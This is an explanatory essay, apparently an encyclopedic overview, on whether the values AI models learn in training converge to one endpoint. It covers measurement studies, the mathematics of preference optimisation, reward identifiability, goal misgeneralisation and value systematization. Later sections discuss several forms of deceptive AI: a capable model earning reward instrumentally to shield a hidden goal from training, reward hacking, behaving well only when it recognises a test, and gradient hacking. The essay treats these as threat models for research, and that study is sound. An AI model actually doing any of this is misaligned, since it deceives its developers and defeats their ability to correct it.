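# Do learned AI values converge toward a determinate endpoint?

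## What it would mean for an AI's values to converge

Value convergence is the idea that the values an artificial intelligence (AI) system acquires in training tend toward a common or final form. Researchers can now test parts of this idea on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These networks develop preferences as they learn from text and from feedback on their answers. Some of the changes seem to have a direction. For example, larger models tend to have more consistent preferences than smaller ones. This does not show whether the changes would ever stop. A determinate endpoint would be one particular set of values that training reaches from a wide range of starting points and that then stays the same.

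Whether AI values converge toward a determinate endpoint affects how much anyone can influence the values of future systems. If they do, the effects of a developer's early choices would disappear over time, and the important question would be whether the endpoint is good. If there are several endpoints or none, early choices and accidents could have lasting effects. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that such lasting effects would make early intervention more powerful but also make it harder to get consistent results from different companies.

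### How researchers infer a model's values

A learned value is a stable tendency, acquired in training, to favour some outcomes or actions over others across many situations. This definition applies whether or not the system feels or wants anything. Researchers cannot yet read such a tendency directly from a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, so they infer it from the model's choices, answers or other behaviour.

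In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of short descriptions of the world and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The answers are stated preferences, as opposed to preferences revealed by what a chooser actually does. The researchers then checked for completeness (the model ranks any two outcomes or is indifferent between them) and transitivity (if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z). Preferences with both properties fit a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, violating transitivity. This is a finding about the form of the preferences, not their content, because a ranking turned upside down is just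 as transitive.

Values can also be measured from free-form answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked each model 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, across 11 topics. They collected five answers to each question and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. They define a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. The method measures expressed values, and a model that writes in favour of a policy might still act differently when carrying out a task.

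*What goals will AIs have?*, an essay on rival hypotheses about future systems, retells a maze experiment that shows how behaviour can also be ambiguous. Researchers trained a small network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top right. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the top-right corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had earned the same reward throughout training, so nobody could have told the two goals apart from the training record. When several different value systems fit all the training data equally well, as here, the values are said to be underdetermined.

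### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each with a training objective, the quantity that training aims to raise or lower. In pre-training, they adjust the model's parameters so that it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, with less error across a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer from a pair. In one common version, developers train a reward model to score answers as human judges would, then train the language model to score well while penalising it for departing from a reference model, an earlier version of itself. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system to act in ways that receive more reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning to reward results they can check, such as whether a program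 passes its tests. Researchers can measure value drift, a change in a model's expressed values during training, by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through.

### Direction without a destination

Most of this training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of error. A model with a single parameter x shows why following that direction at each step need not lead to an endpoint. At each step, the new x is the old x minus the slope of the loss times a small step size, say 0.1.

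Suppose gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 is minimizing the loss x². The slope is 2x, so each step multiplies x by 0.8. Starting from 5, x moves to 4, then 3.2, and on toward 0, and it approaches 0 from the other side if it starts at −5. Zero is an attractor, a state toward which a changing system moves from nearby states. Its basin, the set of starting points that lead there, is the whole number line. If the loss is −x instead, the slope is −1 everywhere, so each step adds 0.1 to x and x grows without end. A plot of a thousand steps would show a steady trend even though x has no endpoint.

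The loss (x²−1)² has two valleys, at −1 and +1, with a hump between them. A run that starts at +0.1 moves to about 0.14, then 0.19, reaches 0.99 after ten steps and ends at +1. A run that starts at −0.1 ends at −1. The slope is also zero at 0, so a run can stay there, but the slightest push sends it away. A push of +0.2 at the beginning of the run from −0.1 carries it over the hump and on to +1, while the same push ten steps later fades and the run returns to −1. Path dependence means that the final state depends on the starting point and on the order of events along the way.

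The target may also move. Suppose the loss is (x−a)², each training step moves x a fifth of the way to a, and a rises by 1 after every step. Then x settles into following a from five units behind. Two runs with different starting points become more alike, because the gap between them shrinks by a fifth at each step, but both keep moving. Something similar could happen to real systems if developers keep changing the data and the rewards.

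The example shows that a slope measured in one place doesn't determine how many resting points there are, if any. It doesn't show which shape is right, and a real model has far too many parameters to draw its loss this way.

The same holds for selection pressure, a tendency of a process to make some traits more common. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that applies the idea to reinforcement learning, treats a model as a collection of internal patterns that gain influence when the actions they lead to earn reward. Under its simplified account of training, at least three kinds of motivation do equally well. A system might seek reward, or continued influence, for its own sake. It might seek some distant goal and behave well in training because that helps it to reach deployment. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow motives that covers every training task.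 All three produce the same best-scoring behaviour in training, so selection for that behaviour does not favour one over another, but they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. The essay therefore considers other influences that could favour one of them, such as what pre-training left behind or which motives are simplest for a network to represent. The argument rests on a causal diagram rather than an experiment, and its author expects real training to stop well short of the best-scoring behaviour.

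### Four claims under one word

People use "convergence" for at least four claims:

- values settle within a single training run;
- runs that differ only in their random seed end with the same values;
- models from different developers grow alike;
- a system that revises its own values reaches a stopping place.

There is direct evidence that values can settle within a run. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same starting model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly moved toward neutrality and instead gave more answers in support of immigration. Both runs settled, but where they settled depended on the data. Repeated runs on the same data can also settle in different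 places, as the example of the loss with two valleys shows.

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training. In fine-tuning, these are the order of the training batches and the initial values of some parameters (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025). *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) frames the general problem as separating the parts of a model's performance that come from its initial condition from the parts that training erases. Results for word prediction are mixed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models of five sizes, with five seeds for each size. After a brief uniform phase, the predictions of models that differed only in seed quickly grew alike, then sharply diverged as the models began to use context, then slowly converged again. The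 smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. Prediction error fell throughout, so the models kept approaching the same target even while they were moving away from each other.

Models that differ only in their random seed can also perform similarly on the training objective but differently on new tasks. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on statements about the geometry of a set of cities, varying only the seed. The final losses fell within a 5% band, but after fine-tuning on a new task, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. The task was artificial and unrelated to values, but it shows that models with similar losses can generalize very differently. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) studied something closer to values,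 namely how readily models complied with harmful requests. It fine-tuned five copies for each pairing of model and dataset. The compliance score rose in every case, but in the most extreme one it could reach 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

Agreement between seeds would still not imply agreement between developers, who use different data and methods. In the one-parameter model, one developer's valley might lie at +3 and another's at −3, and each developer's seeds would all agree. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* distinguishes the two kinds of variation for this reason and leaves open whether they are correlated. Agreement between developers would not imply agreement between training runs either. If each developer trains many varied models and releases the one that does best on a shared set of tests, the released models may look alike even though the runs behind them did not. Similarity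 between developers' models, which researchers have begun to measure, can also come from copying. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat makes models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tends to give neutral replies. Any developer's models trained on such data pick up that tendency, which can be explained without a common endpoint.

Self-revision is a different process from training, and a model that has reached its minimum training loss can still rewrite its instructions if given the chance. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* distinguishes systems with fixed aims from systems whose aims change during their lifetime, and argues that aligning the second kind means designing something to guide those aims to an equilibrium. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the earlier essay, concedes that selection in training leaves out reflection,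 which might be the main cause of an AI's motivations. A self-revising system could also reach an endpoint specific to that system. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models rewrote their own prompts over 54 runs, and the value words in the final prompts overlapped more between runs of the same model (0.587, where 1 is a perfect match) than between different models (0.476). The keyword matching was loose, so these figures give only a rough idea of the values involved.

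### More general and higher

People who describe values as converging often also suggest that the values improve as they change. One value is more general than another if it covers more cases, as "keep your promises" covers more than "keep your promises to friends". Values become more general through value systematization, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Calling a value higher means saying that it is better by some standard, and anyone who says this has to name the standard, which could be the developer's intentions, the considered judgement of the people affected, or moral truth if there is such a thing.

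A value can become more general while getting worse by all of these standards. *The behavioral selection model* gives a reason to expect this. Training on a wide variety of tasks favours motives that still work on new tasks, and one such motive is to seek reward whatever the task. That motive applies in far more cases than a habit of writing tidy code, but few people would call it a higher value. *What goals will AIs have?* lists a hypothesis under which the more general values would eventually also be the higher ones: an objective morality exists, and sufficiently intelligent minds come to understand and obey it. The second claim is at least as contestable as the first, since a mind might understand what morality requires and not care.

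### What would count as evidence of an endpoint

A trend across checkpoints, or from smaller models to larger ones, is evidence of a pressure, and so is a shift that every run shares, like the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. Even a curve that flattens is weak evidence of an endpoint by itself, because developers usually shrink the step size toward the end of a run, so the curve can flatten before the model's values have converged.

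Evidence of convergence would be stronger if change slowed while the pressure continued and runs from different starting points ended in the same place. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) offers an example from language. Model collapse is the loss of variety that can follow when models train on text that earlier models produced. The changes became smaller over successive generations, and the distance between runs with five different seeds, on a standard measure for comparing distributions, fell from 0.042 to 0.019. By the tenth generation, all five runs had similar word frequencies and grammar. This evidence is good but incomplete, because the runs started close together and the endpoint is partly extrapolated, with the fitted curve reaching 95% of its total movement at generation 17.

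A further test is to disturb the system. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes what to expect if a model has settled near one of several attractors: after a small nudge to its parameters, further training brings it back, while a large enough push moves it to another attractor, where it stays. Recovery from small nudges shows that an attractor is stable, but not how many others there are. The corresponding experiment for values would start with models trained to hold sharply opposed values, give them all the same further training until their values had largely stopped changing, and test whether they ended up with the same values and returned to them after a push.

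## What the mathematics of training fixes and what it leaves open

The best case for a determinate endpoint comes from preference optimisation. In one widely used version, training has exactly one best outcome, and a short formula gives it. Developers reward the model for good answers and penalise it for moving away from the reference model. The formula uses four quantities:

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Researchers call the full set of these probabilities the model's policy.
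- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives the same answer.
- r(x,y) is the reward, a score for how good the answer is.
- β, a number greater than zero, sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the model gives. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy has the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this policy is

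π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. More briefly, π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to". The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales.

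The proof starts from the quantity to maximise for a single prompt, which is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref) over the model's answers. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into −β times the average of log(π/(π_ref·exp(r/β))). By the definition of π∗, π_ref·exp(r/β) equals Z·π∗, so the expression becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π∗. Z depends only on the reward, the reference model and β, so training cannot change it. The expression is therefore greatest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π and π∗ are identical.

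Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, with rewards of 0 and 1. The reference model gives the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. With β = 1, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.9, and the second answer's weight becomes 0.1 × 2.718, or about 0.27. Dividing by the total of 1.17 gives the second answer a final probability of about 0.23. This is the best policy, with a net score of 0.16 after subtracting the penalty from the expected reward. Always giving the second answer would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 2.30, for a net score of −1.30. With β = 0.5, the second answer's final probability is 0.45, and with β = 0.1 it is above 0.999.

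If p is the probability of the second answer, the net score has a single peak as p varies from 0 to 1. A run that kept making small changes to p that raised the score would approach that peak from any starting point between 0 and 1, so it would have a determinate endpoint.

### An endpoint that developers choose

This endpoint is fixed only once developers have chosen a reward, a reference model and a β. In the example, reversing the two rewards with β = 1 lowers the second answer's probability from 0.23 to 0.04. Changing the reference model has a large effect when β is large and a small one when β is small, as the following probabilities for the second answer show.

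| β | Reference probability 0.1 | Reference probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | above 0.9999 |

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so that policy depends only on their ratio.

A weak penalty erases the influence of the reference model only when a single answer has the highest reward. When several answers tie for the highest reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five answers, three of which are correct and earn a reward of 1. The reference model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 for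 these answers and zero for the others. Similarly, if a developer rewards programs only for passing their tests, the best policy produces the passing programs in the same proportions as the reference model, however else they differ.

Developers differ in which reference model and what value of β they choose. The reference model is usually the model after instruction tuning, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising posts. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent the training collapse that occurred without the penalty.

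Some developers also move the endpoint during a run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the penalty can come to dominate the loss during training, which shrinks the updates. It therefore periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, partly to avoid "premature convergence". In the two-answer example with β = 1, the first round ends at 0.23. If the developer makes that policy the new reference model and trains again, the second round ends at 0.45, the same endpoint as a single round with β = 0.5. Ten rounds end above 0.999. Each round has a determinate endpoint, but the final result depends on how many rounds the developer runs.

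Other developers remove the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models to reason at length, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because such models have to move far from their starting point. Without the penalty, the optimum may no longer be unique. Dymetman points out that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every policy that is always correct gets the same score, so a model that repeats one correct answer does as well as a model that gives a hundred different correct answers. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained a model to write database queries, a run without the penalty lost variety in its outputs early and its accuracy levelled off. Lowering β from 0.005 to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80 gave better results, though after step 80 that run no longer had a penalised optimum to approach.

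### How close real training comes

The proof compares all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them, and gradient descent may not find the best one it can represent. Dymetman argues that this matters most when β is small. In his five-answer example, one policy is correct 93% of the time and gives the correct answers in exactly the ideal proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. When β is small enough, the second policy scores higher because the 5-point difference in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Dymetman suggests that this explains why reinforcement learning often makes models more accurate but less varied. If a network can't reach the ideal policy, training may push it toward a few correct answers instead, and the formula for π∗ does not predict which ones.

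Two procedures with the same optimum can give different results. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference model after each round with keeping the original reference model and dividing β by the round number. If every round reaches its optimum, the two procedures have the same target in each round. In practice, resetting worked better. The researchers attribute this to the new reference model keeping training close to the good policies found in the previous round, which a smaller β does not do.

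A model that perfectly matched the distribution of its pre-training text would make the same predictions whatever its random seed. To measure how far real models are from this, Fehlauer and colleagues calculated the average KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models that differed only in their seed. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) They used models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters and 4,662 tokens of text held out from training.

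The models grew more alike between training steps 16 and 256, as they learned how common each token is, and then grew apart until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ones did not. The researchers found the same broad pattern when they tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

The final differences also varied across tokens. On rare tokens, models with different seeds ended further apart than they had been before training. Predictions of function words such as "the" and "of" converged more than predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the largest models, predictions of nouns ended about as far apart as they had started, or further. Nouns, verbs and adjectives carry most of what a sentence claims or recommends, so models can agree closely on grammar while differing on content. The study did not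 measure values, so it does not show that the models' values differ. Its models were also tiny by current standards, and the larger ones converged faster late in training, so differences between seeds might be smaller in today's models.

### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Even if training reached its optimum, the resulting behaviour might fit many different rewards. A reward function is identifiable if the data rule out every alternative. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much uncertainty about the reward remains with different kinds of data, even when the amount is infinite.

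The best-known source of ambiguity is potential-based shaping. A developer can give each state a potential Φ, which can be any number but must be zero wherever an episode ends. The developer then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a robot's reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The added terms cancel along any route, apart from an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the best route stays the same.

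For example, suppose a robot can reach the kitchen through the hall or the garden. Both routes take two moves, and only the second move earns a reward, which is 10 from the hall and 8 from the garden. With γ = 0.9, the hall route is worth 9 and the garden route 7.2. If the hall is then given a potential of 5 and everywhere else a potential of zero, entering the hall earns 4.5 and going from the hall to the kitchen earns 5, so the hall route is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The robot's best behaviour is the same under both reward functions, even though being in the hall seems good in itself under the second and is only a way to reach the kitchen under the first.

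Skalse and colleagues show that knowing every optimal action leaves open a wider family of reward functions than potential-based shaping alone produces. Knowing a policy that sometimes takes worse actions, with probabilities that depend on how much worse they are, narrows this family. The remaining reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping and changes that leave the average reward of each action the same.

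Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. If a learned value is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others, two reward functions that always produce the same choices hardly describe different values. But they may produce different choices in a new environment. Suppose pressing a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as a reward of 101 for red and −99 for blue, so the two are equivalent in training. If the button always leads to the blue room after deployment, pressing it is worth 1 under the first reward and −99 under the second.

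Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When actions have different effects in deployment than in training, a reward function that fits the training environment perfectly can assign those actions any average value. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, as in the rooms example. It concerns what an observer could infer from data, but a real learning algorithm would not choose among the possible reward functions at random. When the two environments have little in common, Skalse and colleagues expect the learned reward function to depend mostly on the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

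For language models, the reward is easier to recover in one respect, because the formula for π∗ can be rearranged to give r = β log(π∗/π_ref) + β log Z. An observer who knew the reference model and β, and knew that training had reached its optimum, could recover the reward for every answer up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that this constant doesn't affect the best policy. But the observer would recover the reward the developers used, not the reason the model gives its answers. In practice, developers usually start from a limited number of comparisons between answers, and *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that many different reward models can explain the same comparisons. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) treats the conditions for identifying a language model's underlying reward from its behaviour as an open question. It suggests estimating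 the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour instead of picking one, so that developers could bound the probability of harmful actions in new situations.

### Goals that come apart outside training

The proof of which policy is best covers only the prompts used in training. Other prompts do not enter the objective, so any way of answering them scores equally well, but a trained network still has to answer them somehow. The same training data can also support several descriptions of what the model has learned. If English-speaking raters reward polite answers, they reward both politeness and English, and we can't tell from those answers which of these, if either, the model will come to value.

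Experiments with game-playing agents first showed this clearly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Its causes include features of the environment that are correlated with reward in training but not afterwards. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple game in which the agent must avoid enemies and collect a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and moved the coin to the middle, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

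Later work has looked at how strong this effect is and how to prevent it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A second algorithm, which kept learning in the new levels without reward information, went back for coins that the standard agent missed. A simpler remedy, from the 2022 study, was to place the coin at random within the last fifth of each training level, which taught the agent to find coins anywhere in the level. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) similarly concludes that the failure requires either too little variety in training or a substitute goal that matches the intended one only during training.

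Greater variety in training rules out some goals but can never rule out all the alternatives. An agent that collects coins everywhere in CoinRun might still ignore coins in a different game. The failures followed a pattern, however. Agents kept running to the right, even though many stranger goals fitted the training levels equally well. *What goals will AIs have?* points out that the network in the maze experiment described earlier could have learned to seek the cheese in the top-right corner and avoid it everywhere else. That goal would also have earned full reward, but the network didn't learn it. The learning process can therefore settle on the same goal repeatedly even when the training data fits many others.

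### Are a capable system's goals a free parameter?

Some AI safety researchers argue that this problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Suppose a system knows it is in training and has a long-term goal. It could reason that a low reward would lead training to change that goal, making the goal less likely to be achieved. It therefore tries to earn as much reward as possible, whatever the goal is. Training only changes the model in response to differences in reward, so if every goal leads to the same rewarded behaviour, training does not favour one goal over another. On this view, a highly capable system could have almost any goal and do equally well in training.

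If every goal produced the same behaviour, training would put no pressure on the model's goal. The KL penalty would not add any, since it depends only on the model's answers, which would be identical too. Without that pressure, the goal would stay where earlier training left it rather than become random. Suppose a model has two parameters, a for skill and g for its goal, and a loss of (a−1)². With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent closes a fifth of the gap between a and 1 at each step and never changes g. Skill therefore converges to 1 in every run, while g keeps its starting value, whether that is 0.7 or −0.4.

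A very weak extra pressure can change this result. Neural networks have a simplicity bias: among solutions that fit the data, training tends to find simpler ones. Adding 0.01g² to the loss is a crude stand-in for this bias. Each step then reduces g by 0.2%, so g takes about 350 steps to halve, while the gap in skill halves in about three. The goal would still depend mostly on its starting point after a short run, but it would end near zero from any starting point if the run were long enough. Whether early training or simplicity decides the outcome could therefore depend on how long training lasts and how strong the bias is.

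*What goals will AIs have?* includes the hypothesis that, if almost any goal would motivate a system to do well in training, the system might end up with whichever suitable goal is simplest or most natural for it. That would make goals more predictable than the free-parameter argument implies, but not necessarily better. In CoinRun, for example, running to the right was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin. It is also unclear what counts as simple for a neural network. The maze network learned to go to the top-right corner and then look for the cheese, although "go to the corner" is a shorter description. The essay calls predicting which concepts are easy to learn as goals "more an art than a science". If the simplest goal depends on a network's architecture and the concepts it already has, it could differ between developers' models.

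Early training could also matter more directly. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of authors and characters, and later training may make one of them the default. The essay mentions a preliminary experiment in which models trained on documents about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored) became more likely to do it themselves. It is unclear whether extensive reinforcement learning would remove such effects, although experiments have begun to measure how values drift during training. Defenders of the free-parameter argument reply that further training may replace the parts of the network that held the earlier goal and build a more capable system with a different goal. In the two-parameter model, improving *a* would then also disturb *g*. Early goals would be less likely to last, but their replacements would still depend on the details of training.

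The argument also makes strong assumptions about the system. Before a model understands that it is in training, its goals affect how it behaves and therefore how much reward it earns. Even afterwards, a model that has to work out each time why earning reward serves its goal might be slower or make more mistakes than one that simply wants to do the task, and training could favour the second model even if the difference was small. A commenter on the essay suggests that the argument may apply to a system that wants to bring about particular outcomes but not to one that acts on virtues or rules. A model with a firm habit of honesty might tell the truth even when lying would earn more reward, and training would weaken the habit if that happened often. Goals would then affect reward, so training would not be neutral between them.

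Reward might instead determine the endpoint by becoming the goal itself. The argument for this is that a system pursuing anything else will sometimes miss out on reward, and each time, training will push it toward pursuing reward more directly. Alex Turner disagrees in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward shapes what a system does without necessarily becoming something the system wants. REINFORCE, the simplest rule for training on reward, illustrates his point. After each action, it changes the model's parameters to make that action more likely, and the size of the change is proportional to the reward. This strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the action. If an agent found the cheese because it was drawn to cheese, that tendency gets stronger. A tendency to think about reward gets stronger only if it was already present and contributed to the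 action.

Turner explains how a system could come to want something other than reward. Training can only strengthen tendencies that have already appeared, so the order in which they appear matters. The argument doesn't prove that reward-seeking won't appear. A long run on varied tasks gives it many chances to appear, and once it does, it may earn slightly more reward than the alternatives. *What goals will AIs have?* lists several reasons why reward-seeking might still not become dominant. It might rarely do better than other goals, training has a finite number of steps, and some other goal might match reward perfectly throughout training. The human case gives a similar reason for doubt, since most people don't devote their lives to maximising either pleasure or genetic fitness.

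The essay's three human forecasters gave probabilities of 50%, 20% and 5% that reward would feature prominently in the goals of a future AI that automates AI research. For goals that merely correlate with reward in training or are useful for many purposes, they gave 50%, 50% and 80% respectively, so two of them thought such goals more likely than reward. The essay also suggests testing for reward-seeking by offering a model a large reward for clearly breaking its written rules. Breaking them would be evidence that the model values reward more than the rules, but compliance would be harder to interpret, since a model that recognised the test might behave well for the sake of some other goal.

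## Whether values that grow more general must end in one place

Simplicity bias may also act on the values a model already has. Over a long training run, a few broad values might replace many narrow ones. If only one set of broad values were simple enough, models with very different starting values could all end up with it.

Richard Ngo's essay *Value systematization*, which introduced the term, explains how this could happen by comparing it to progress in science. Physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as a collection of traits that increased genetic fitness. By "values" Ngo means things an agent wants for their own sake (also called final or terminal goals), as opposed to instrumental goals, which it wants only as a means to something else.

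### From many narrow values to a few broad ones

Values start out narrow because training rewards particular strategies on particular tasks. Ngo expects an early general-purpose AI to learn some values that its users approve of, such as obedience and honesty, and some they approve of only in certain contexts, such as curiosity or gaining access to more tools. It may also learn values that users dislike but reward by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy when it isn't.

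The system then meets situations that these values don't settle, because two of them conflict or because it is unclear whether, say, leaving something out counts as lying. A broader value can give a single answer where the narrow ones gave none or several. Once the system adopts it, the older values may survive only as means to it. Ngo gives the example of a person who values honesty for its own sake and then becomes a utilitarian (someone who judges actions by how much welfare they produce). The person concludes that honesty matters only for its results and starts lying whenever that is useful.

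How general an agent's values become depends on a trade-off between simplicity and preserving the values and goals it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism. He argues that conservatism is the counterpart of a scientific theory's need to fit the data as well as be simple. Utilitarianism is simple but contradicts many ordinary moral judgements, so it appeals mainly to people who care much more about simplicity than conservatism. Extending concern from friends and family to a wider circle contradicts less of what people already value.

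To illustrate the trade-off, suppose an agent has ten narrow values, each of which adds 1 to its total penalty. Each judgement that a new set of values would overturn adds c, so a higher c means a more conservative agent. Two broad values, A and B, each have a complexity of 3 and would overturn two judgements, but not the same two. A third, extreme value has a complexity of 1 and would overturn eight.

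| Values | Total cost if c = 0.2 | If c = 1 | If c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten narrow values | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A or B | 3.4 | 5 | 11 |
| Extreme value | 2.6 | 9 | 33 |

The optimal choice is the extreme value when c is 0.2, A or B when c is 1, and no change when c is 4. When c is 1, A and B tie, so which one the agent adopts depends on chance or the order of events. The choice then lasts, because switching from A to B would mean overturning four judgements without making the agent's values any simpler.

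Ngo suggests several features of deep learning that could produce the two sides of the trade-off. Gradient descent has a bias towards simplicity, which developers often strengthen with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. This bias is the usual explanation for grokking, in which a network that already fits its training data becomes much better at new examples after further training. Ngo sums up value systematization as "grokking values". Simplicity could also come from a model's reasoning. If developers reward a model for accurately stating its intentions before each task, it may learn to favour intentions that are quick to describe and justify.

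Conservatism could come from the small steps of gradient descent, which change a network's representation of its values only slowly. The training signal can also weaken as it passes back through a network, so values stored in the early layers may change least. Developers may also encourage conservatism deliberately, since a model whose core values often shifted would be unreliable. Ngo warns against measuring conservatism by how far the parameters move. A small change could leave most goals in place and still alter which are ends and which are means.

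The model may also take part in the process. It might reason about how to weigh two goals in an unfamiliar situation, and training would then build its conclusion into the parameters. It might even work out which new values would best unify its current ones and behave so that training reinforces them, which researchers call gradient hacking.

These are possible causes, and Ngo acknowledges that the whole account is very speculative. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no clear case of an AI systematizing even its beliefs in this explicit, high-level way. He offered grokking as the closest example.

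### One starting set, several broad values

Ngo's examples show that an AI's starting values do little to determine which general values it ends up with. An AI that values obedience and human morality might systematize them into doing what a human would have wanted in some idealised setting. One that values obedience and appearing trustworthy might systematize them into getting high reward. These are different starting points, but a single model could easily have all three values, and its obedience could then become part of either broader value. If it also valued coordinating with other AIs, that could combine with human morality to become benevolence towards other agents in general. A developer who knew every narrow value in the model would still not know how they would combine.

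Some of these broad values might be temporary. Ngo points out that "get high reward" is a very simple aim during training but has no clear meaning once training ends and nothing is giving rewards. He expects further systematization to push a model towards values that apply in more contexts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that an AI could avoid the problem by caring about reward only in episodes that enter its training data. Ngo replies that this condition has many unclear edge cases, such as what to do when several versions of the model are in training at once. If Ngo is right, the pressure towards generality rules out some candidate values, but it would have to rule out all but one to produce a determinate endpoint.

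Simplicity alone may not lead values to a single endpoint. In an old thought experiment, an AI's values become so simple that it wants only to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape. Ngo gives two reasons to doubt this outcome. First, a moderately conservative agent would find such a goal alien and resist moving towards it. He expects early general-purpose AIs to be more conservative than people, because human brains have tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more. Second, simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses. Someone who doesn't believe in gods, for example, is unlikely to value doing what God wants. Even a superintelligent system would have concepts at many scales, so maximising power or intelligence could be about as simple for it as making molecular shapes, and maximising human flourishing might be only slightly less simple. Several very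 different values could therefore rank near the top for simplicity, and two systems with different concepts might rank them differently.

Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose a model has learned to value acquiring resources, and developers then fine-tune it in environments where money is the only resource. Valuing money there earns the same reward as valuing resources, so if money is the simpler concept, the broader value may disappear. People sometimes change in the same way. Someone who began by wanting to do good in general may come to care mainly about one cause.

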